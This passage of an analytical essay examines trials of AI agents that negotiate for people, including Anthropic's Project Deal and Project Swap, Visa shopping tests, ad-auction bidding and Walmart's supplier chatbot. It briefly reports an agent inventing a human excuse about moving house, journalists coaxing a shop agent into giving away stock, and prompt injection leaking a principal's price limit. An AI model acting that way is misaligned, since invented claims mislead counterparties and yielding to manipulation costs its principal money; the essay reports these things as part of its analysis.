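| Price when buying | −$2.45 | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | .378 |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars was a meaningful share of it. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 5.7 purchases and sales per person in each market. Two extra deals is therefore a large advantage, and the better prices would add up to roughly $15 over 5.7 deals.

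In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

The buyer saved the $27 that the seller lost. The price effects in the table also shift money from one side to the other, and they almost cancel out when both sides upgrade. By these estimates, two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. A participant gains by being the only one to upgrade, but if everyone upgrades, prices stay about the same and everyone pays for the larger model.

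Some of Opus's extra deals probably replaced deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made, though any that added to total trade could be a real gain, because both sides can benefit from a trade. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. One of those three was also all-Opus and the gap may be due to chance, but there's no sign here that better agents greatly increased total trade.

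One of Anthropic's comparisons probably overstates the advantage. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. This is more than twice the $2.45 estimate based on prices for the same item, so much of the gap may come from differences in what was for sale. Anthropic also cautions that the same-item estimates cover only completed deals and could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

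### Satisfaction that did not follow the results

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had made. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals.

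The evidence for this is thin, though it may well be right. Of the 28 people, 20 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people really do prefer what a stronger agent gets them, a test this small would miss that preference about half the time. The satisfaction ratings are also compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.7 points. A rise that large would be almost as big as the improvement Yang and Nyarko measured when a model renegotiated people's deals.

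Both ends of the fairness scale mark unfair deals, so an average of 4 could come from deals that were all fair or from an even mix of deals that cheated the buyer and deals that cheated the seller. If the ends stood for the two roles, an Opus agent that charged too much as a seller and paid too little as a buyer could still average 4.

The 11 people who preferred their Haiku bundle were also not necessarily wrong. Only 161 items sold in more than one of the four markets, so the bundles' contents must have differed a lot. Someone who wanted a particular painting could reasonably prefer the market in which she got it, even if her agent overpaid by $2.45.

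Some participants didn't want the best price, and their generosity appears as a loss in an analysis of prices. One told Claude that he was trading with coworkers, so it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

There are at least two explanations for why satisfaction didn't clearly follow price. People may not have known they could have done better, or they may have known and not cared much about a few dollars. As in the survey about the advisor and the delegate, learning the facts should change people's minds only if they had been mistaken about the money.

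If the seller of the folding bicycle would have accepted $30, a sale at $38 leaves her better off, and she might call it fair. But her approval would be informed only if she also knew that the same buyer would pay $65 to a seller with a better agent. Her rating of the $38 sale can't show how she would react to learning this.

The rankings come closer to measuring endorsement, because participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas a real seller would see only one. But participants didn't know how the markets differed, so they couldn't tell a weak agent from bad luck. Anthropic could fairly easily tell them and ask them to rank the bundles again.

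People can also approve of an outcome without knowing how their agent behaved. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted. While they were arranging it, one of the agents apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic attributes such details to Claude playing the part of a person online. The two employees and the dog went on the outing anyway. The made-up excuse did no harm here, but one in a lease negotiation might bother the person it was attributed to.

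Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. These answers concern the service as a whole, not individual deals. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. On that view, a user might accept losing $15 to worse prices to avoid haggling over a used plush toy. But users can only judge whether the loss is worth it if they have some idea of how large it is.

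### Asking for a hard bargain

Other participants wanted their agents to be tough, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". To see whether this helped, Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark the ones that asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = .43), and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more (p = .78). Neither difference was statistically significant.

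Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic took this into account, the difference fell to about $1 (p = .28). The $1 figure is hard to interpret because the footnote describes a regression on the share of the gap between asking price and minimum price that the agent captured, which isn't measured in dollars.

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but its numbers don't quite establish this. The estimate for aggressive buyers is compatible with anything from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, and that range includes a saving as large as the $2.45 from having Opus.

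The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions. People who asked for tough bargaining may have differed in other ways, such as owning more expensive things. An asking price is itself an instruction, so if naming a high price is part of what makes a seller aggressive, controlling for it removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Telling an agent to start at $90 may matter a great deal even if telling it to be tough does nothing.

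Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in tension with Imas and colleagues' results. The two may still be compatible, since a Project Deal participant might mention a preferred style only briefly in a chat that covered everything she wanted to buy and sell.

The agents could follow a style. One participant, Rowan, asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent kept this up through every listing. In its advertisement seeking a bicycle, the agent also said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65. Few human buyers would start by revealing their budget, but it's impossible to say whether doing so raised the price.

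### What the agents did not know

At the exchange, one participant found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but the purchase was a mistake, made because Claude had no information that he already owned the snowboard. Counting budget breaches, as the simulations did, would not have caught it.

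Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a follow-up trial that measured this kind of ignorance directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on an open floor to find each of them a book they would enjoy more.

Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one the agent had formed from the chat. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order.

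Ten books make 45 pairs, and the typical agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, while random guessing would get 50%, or 22 to 23 pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is. Many of the agent's mistakes may have been about books the person liked almost equally, and those would matter little. If it was wrong just as often when comparing favourites with books the person disliked, it would misjudge nearly two in five possible swaps.

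A market like this can miss good trades because the agents lack accurate information about what their principals want, or because they trade poorly. Suppose Ana has a history book, Ben has a novel, and each would prefer the other's book. If Ana's agent has been wrongly informed that she dislikes novels, it will turn down the swap, however well it negotiates. Even if both agents have accurate information, they may fail to agree or never find each other.

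In principle, the participants' own rankings make it possible to separate losses due to missing information from losses due to trading. One can work out the best allocation of books using people's true rankings, then the best allocation using only what the agents believed, and score both by the true rankings. Any difference between the two scores is due to missing information. If the agents' actual trades score lower than the second allocation, that further loss is due to trading.

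Anthropic found that the agents did well once trading began, and that missing information accounted for most of the shortfall. This result is valuable because most of the simulations couldn't have found it. Their researchers wrote the principal's values into the prompt, so the agents weren't missing that information.

Computer scientists expected this. In 2017, Tim Baarslag and colleagues named *preference elicitation*, or finding out what the user wants, as one of the main obstacles to wider use of negotiating agents, and *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) still cited their list of challenges. Users then typically had to give a numerical score to every term that might come up, whereas now they can chat about novels for five minutes. This makes elicitation far less tedious and is probably the main reason trials like these are possible, but judging by the 61% figure,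 it still doesn't seem very accurate.

The problem also affects other companies' agents and other goods. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the payments company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. The shopper volunteered only some of their needs, so the agent had to ask the right questions to learn the rest. For instance, a television might have to work with a child's games console and come with a 30-day return window. Agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time, and a Claude agent came third with 76%.

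Better models therefore seem to help with elicitation as well as haggling, although price is an imperfect guide to quality. The five most expensive models in Visa's test succeeded 67% of the time and the five cheapest 50%. The test was also easier than real life because another AI agent played the shopper, with a fixed list of needs, so there was always a right answer to find. Real consumers, as Roberts points out, are often unsure what they want. People ranking ten books they haven't read are often unsure too.

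After the trading, Anthropic reran each Project Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because this time the researchers set the instructions themselves. What people tell their agents still matters, though, because most of the loss came from things people hadn't told them. This suggests that people would do better to spend the five minutes explaining what they want rather than how to bargain for it.

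### Whether a final check would help

A simpler remedy for the snowboard purchase would have been for the agent to ask the buyer before closing the deal. This would have taken little of anyone's time, since with 186 deals among 69 people, each participant would have confirmed between five and six purchases or sales on average. Waiting for confirmation would have slowed the agents down, and some sellers might have found another buyer in the meantime, but nobody in this market was in a hurry.

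Pressing "approve" might not amount to informed approval. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. When they had to make a judgement call, they chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. The researchers had assigned that option at random, so the analysts weren't simply agreeing with good advice.

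People probably know more about their own belongings than an analyst knows about an ambiguous dataset. Almost anyone would reject a second copy of a snowboard they already own. But a seller who sees "$38, recommended" has little to compare the price with, and her agent chooses what to tell her. A final check is therefore likely to catch purchases that people plainly don't want but much less likely to catch bad prices, which were the harm the weaker model caused.

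### Colleagues with $100

In both trials, a company tested its own models on its own staff. The participants in Project Deal had volunteered, and people who work at an AI company are presumably more tolerant of agents than most, so the satisfaction scores and the 46% who would pay probably overstate how the general public would respond. Staff may also be unusually good at briefing Claude, in which case ordinary users would lose even more from information missing from their briefs.

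Anthropic published findings that don't flatter its products, such as the poor deals that Haiku got and the duplicate snowboard. But the finding that the better model gets people better deals, and that people without it don't notice, could also help sell the more expensive model.

Participants in Project Deal were colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not try to create an especially competitive or adversarial market. Its employees were less friendly in Project Vend, an earlier trial in which Claude ran a small shop. Anthropic described them as "not entirely typical customers" because they immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave. In Project Deal, participants could reach other people's agents only through their own, which may have limited such attempts. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* dealt directly with an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom, and they talked it into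 giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Both agents in every Project Deal negotiation were also versions of Claude. In Liang and Xu's simulations, the split varied greatly between companies' models, so the gap between Opus and Haiku may be a poor guide to what happens when a Claude agent negotiates with one from another developer.

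Low stakes probably affect the results in both directions. Someone selling a house would spend more than ten minutes briefing her agent, which should reduce the loss from missing information, and she would be much more likely to check the price against other sales. But a buyer with hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake would have far more reason to pay for a better agent than hers.

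## Records from advertising auctions and procurement

Advertising auctions involve much more money, and software has bid in them for firms for more than a decade. A search engine holds an auction whenever somebody enters a query, and the winning advertisers pay if that person clicks their ads. According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), advertisers increasingly give an agent a goal, such as a minimum return on each dollar spent, and let it choose the bids.

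An advertiser can easily check whether the agent met such a goal. If a shop asked for $4 of sales per advertising dollar and got $4.20, the agent followed its instructions. But the shop doesn't know whether a better agent would have got $6, so its satisfaction isn't informed approval. The shop also can't assume that bids will settle, because even simple agents of this kind can produce bids that keep cycling.

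### Working out what a click is worth

To judge whether an agent bids well, researchers need to know what a click is worth to the advertiser, but auction records contain only bids, clicks and payments. Economists usually assume that the auction has reached a Nash equilibrium, then calculate which values would make the observed bids best responses. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, considered the equilibrium assumption unrealistic in a market where new campaigns start every day. They assumed only that each advertiser has low regret, meaning that her bids earned nearly as much as the best fixed bid would have.

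Suppose an advertiser's bids brought her 100 clicks in a week for $100. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a lower one 80 clicks for $70. If she has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most the extra $40, so she values a click at no more than $2. The 20 clicks she would have lost with the lower bid were worth at least the $30 it would have saved, so she values a click at $1.50 or more.

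In general, say that a fixed bid *b* would have brought Δ*P*(*b*) more clicks and cost Δ*C*(*b*) more. A value per click *v* fits the data with regret of at most ε if, for every *b*,

*v* Δ*P*(*b*) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*) + ε.

Allowing the advertiser $5 of regret widens the range to between $1.25 and $2.25.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to one week of data from nine accounts on Bing. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these were more likely to bid with software. Each account had many *listings*, which are individual ads with their own bids. For each listing, the researchers picked the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

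Almost 30% of listings had essentially no regret. The others were spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%, which means some earned 40% less than they could have with a fixed bid. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of a click's estimated value. The researchers interpret high regret as a sign that bidders were still learning, but one week of data can't show whether regret on those listings later fell.

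These estimates are of little use for judging endorsement, because the researchers infer what the principal wants from what her agent does. If the agent keeps buying clicks that the firm doesn't need, they will conclude that the firm values clicks highly. If the firm exaggerated its value to its own agent, as it sometimes should according to Kolumbus and Nisan's theory, the estimate will probably reflect the exaggeration. Because the researchers chose the values that minimise regret, true regret is at least as high as their estimate of it.

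Testing the method requires bidders whose true values are known. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested it on 120 bidders in a laboratory. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, describe the results as mixed. The method accurately recovered the values of bidders for whom winning was worth a lot, but those with values so low that they should have dropped out got frustrated and sometimes bid irrationally.

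### Predicting the next bid

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested theories of how advertisers learn by using them to predict the bids of several thousand Bing advertisers over two weeks. They fitted each prediction method to the first 90% of an advertiser's bids and predicted the rest. In a harder test, they fitted the methods to night-time bids and predicted daytime bids, which were much higher.

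The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid. The two tests covered different lengths of time, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Best response to the whole record | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Small steps in the profitable direction (a no-regret rule) | 12.0% | 16.5% |
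| Machine learning from the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |

Noti and Syrgkanis conclude that no-regret learning describes advertisers better than constant best response. This seems right, but most of the improvement in the ordinary test came from assuming that advertisers avoid large changes. Best response to the whole record, which is also a no-regret rule under suitable conditions, predicted almost as badly as best response to the last hour. The evidence that advertisers adjust gradually is therefore stronger than the evidence for any theory of what they are trying to minimise.

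When the researchers assumed that advertisers also cared about how visible their ads were, the median prediction error fell further, from 9.3% to 7.8%. If firms pay partly to be seen, an agent that maximised only the profit from clicks would pursue the wrong goal for them, however low its regret.

### Advertisers who ignored the recommended bid

Jalaly and colleagues studied a case in which advertisers could choose whether to take a program's advice. Between 2014 and 2016, the property website Zillow ran auctions for advertising space in several local markets. Human estate agents placed their own bids, and Zillow recommended a bid that would show their ads as often as possible within their budget.

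New bidders followed the recommendation in fewer than half of their bid changes. The researchers compared what 72 bidders in six busy markets earned with what the recommended bid would have earned. Half did equally well, in some cases because they had followed the advice. Another 21 did better and 15 did worse.

Jalaly and colleagues attribute the low take-up to distrust of Zillow, and argue that the company should have set everyone's bid to the recommended one. Their results only partly support this, since more bidders beat the recommendation than fell short of it. However, they estimated each bidder's value by assuming her own bids were as sensible as possible, which biases the comparison in the bidders' favour.

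Use of the recommended bid rose to nearly 100% among bidders who had been in the auctions for more than five months. This is closer to endorsement than anything in the Bing data, because these bidders had tried the alternative and could see their results. But some of the rise may have come from sceptical bidders leaving, and the study excluded bidders who stayed only briefly. Also, if everyone's bids had been automatic, bidders could not have run the experiments that taught them to trust the advice.

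### How far auctions resemble bargaining

In both auctions and bargaining, an agent can learn from repeated results how much to offer. But in an auction a fixed rule sets the price, and the agents don't exchange messages or make concessions. If an advertiser bids too low, it loses a click to a rival, and the search engine still sells the space. But if the bicycle buyer's agent offers too little, there may be no sale, and the whole $40 gain would be lost.

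Auctions also produce much better records than negotiations. Microsoft's system already had the rivals' bids, so it could recalculate each auction as if an advertiser had bid differently, using 12 multiples of the actual bid that ranged from 0.1 to 5. Nobody can recalculate a negotiation this way, because a different opening offer would have changed the other side's replies.

### Walmart's chatbot and its suppliers

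Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, because paying human buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it gained, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022). In January 2021, Walmart began a pilot in Canada with software licensed from Pactum, in which a chatbot negotiated for Walmart with people representing the suppliers. DeWitt led the pilot for Walmart, so the article is partly the company's own account.

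Later figures come from ASCM, an association for supply-chain professionals, which cites Forbes for the main results. The chatbot reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 3%. It worked within limits Walmart had set on terms such as payment and termination, and could run 2,000 negotiations at once. More than 80% of suppliers called the system straightforward. They also liked having time to consider Walmart's offers.

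The suppliers' reactions are encouraging but mostly concern the procedure. A supplier can find a chatbot easy to use and still resent the terms, and a small supplier may hesitate to criticise such a large customer. The 3% saving is also hard to interpret. It could come from a lower price, in which case the supplier loses what the buyer saves, or from a trade that also gave the supplier something it valued, such as faster payment.

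We also don't know what happened to the 32% of suppliers who didn't reach a deal. The suppliers who agreed probably preferred the new terms if they could have refused and kept their old ones. But if they feared losing Walmart's business, some may have accepted worse terms than they already had.

A person at each supplier read the terms and decided whether to accept them, so only Walmart had delegated its bargaining. The programme is therefore useful evidence about people negotiating with an agent, but not about two agents settling terms that neither principal has seen.

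### Agents on both sides

Companies differ in how much they let their agents decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre, reports that a person at Maersk approves each final agreement, while Walmart's agents settle some restocking terms without human approval. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom are in between. Maersk's agent got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The agent may have learned to find better deals, or the supplier may have learned to give in, as a no-regret learner does when the other side never lowers its demand.

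Liang and Xu list other deployments, including procurement software used by Boeing and BP, Alibaba's Accio (which negotiates with suppliers), and an agent that bargains for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. In each of these, they describe an agent on only one side of the negotiation.

There is very little public evidence of negotiations with agents on both sides. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (April 2026) reported that contract work between two parties was not yet fully autonomous, and that Pactum's agent assisted in negotiations but did not lead them. This is hard to reconcile with MIT's account of Walmart, unless the two describe different products. An article excerpted by Human Progress describes bots negotiating on both sides as something that "could soon" happen. Project Deal, a trial among colleagues, is still a better-documented example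 of two-sided bargaining over real goods than anything from ordinary commerce.

Businesses may not want to negotiate with a customer's agent. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, raises this possibility with the head of CarEdge, which has an interest in the answer because it sells automated negotiation to car buyers. If dealers can turn such agents away, records of completed purchases will cover only dealers willing to negotiate with them, and may make the agents look more successful than they are.

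### Rules for agents that meet

Developers have started working on rules for this kind of bargaining before it becomes common. The Financial Times report on Anthropic's talks with law firms relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网, one source said the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The company also wanted agents to be suspicious of other agents without becoming "paranoid", a word Colliander quotes.

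The right amount of suspicion is hard to set. An agent that trusts every message may reveal its principal's limit in response to a prompt injection, but one that treats every claim as a trick would ignore a genuine service record for the bicycle and might miss a good deal.

An agent's restraint towards the other side also leaves its principal worse off, and Project Swap gives a rough idea of how much. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and half to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the cooperative agents took books that their principals had ranked lower so that nobody would go without. A participant might be happy with that among colleagues but not if her agent made the same concession to a car dealer. If developers build such restraint into agents, users should at least know about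 it when they sign the agent's instructions.

In its report on Project Swap, Anthropic compares agents with human representatives such as US stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price and pass a licensing exam. Anthropic suggests that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. Testing for understanding would address the trial's main problem, missing information about what people wanted. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, asks who will protect users' interests if companies write the rules themselves. An outside body could run the tests, but it would need access to records that companies currently keep private.

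### Records that would help

Many of these records probably exist. Pactum says on a sales page, *Capture savings*, that its system records every offer, counteroffer and decision, along with limits the customer sets beforehand. An auditor could use such logs to check whether deals were authorised and how the agents reached them. The logs don't show what each side would have had without a deal, what other deals were possible, or what the principals thought of the result once they knew the facts.

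No-deal values are the easiest to collect. Pactum's system already tracks suppliers who decline, so a company could follow up and record the terms those suppliers ended up with. Both sides could also write down their reservation values before the talks and give them to a researcher who doesn't share them with the agents. They would then have less reason to lie, because the values couldn't affect the price.

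Finding out what other deals were possible requires an experiment. A retailer could randomly assign suppliers to a human buyer or an agent, or give its agent different opening offers. Pactum suggests a pilot of about 150 negotiations. With half in each group and a deal rate near 68%, the pilot would have a good chance of detecting only differences in that rate of about 20 percentage points or more. With 1,000 in each group, the threshold falls to about six points. A company that can run 2,000 negotiations at once could run an experiment of that size.

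The principals' own judgement of the deals is the hardest data to get. Companies that require human approval could publish how often reviewers reject a deal and why. A low rejection rate might mean only that reviewers click "approve" without reading, so a company could include a few deliberately bad deals to check whether reviewers notice. It could also choose completed deals at random and, months later, show the principals the full conversation, the terms at which the other side would have walked away, and prices from similar contracts, then ask whether they would approve the deal again. Contract renewals are easier to track, but a supplier may renew because it never learned that Walmart would have paid more.
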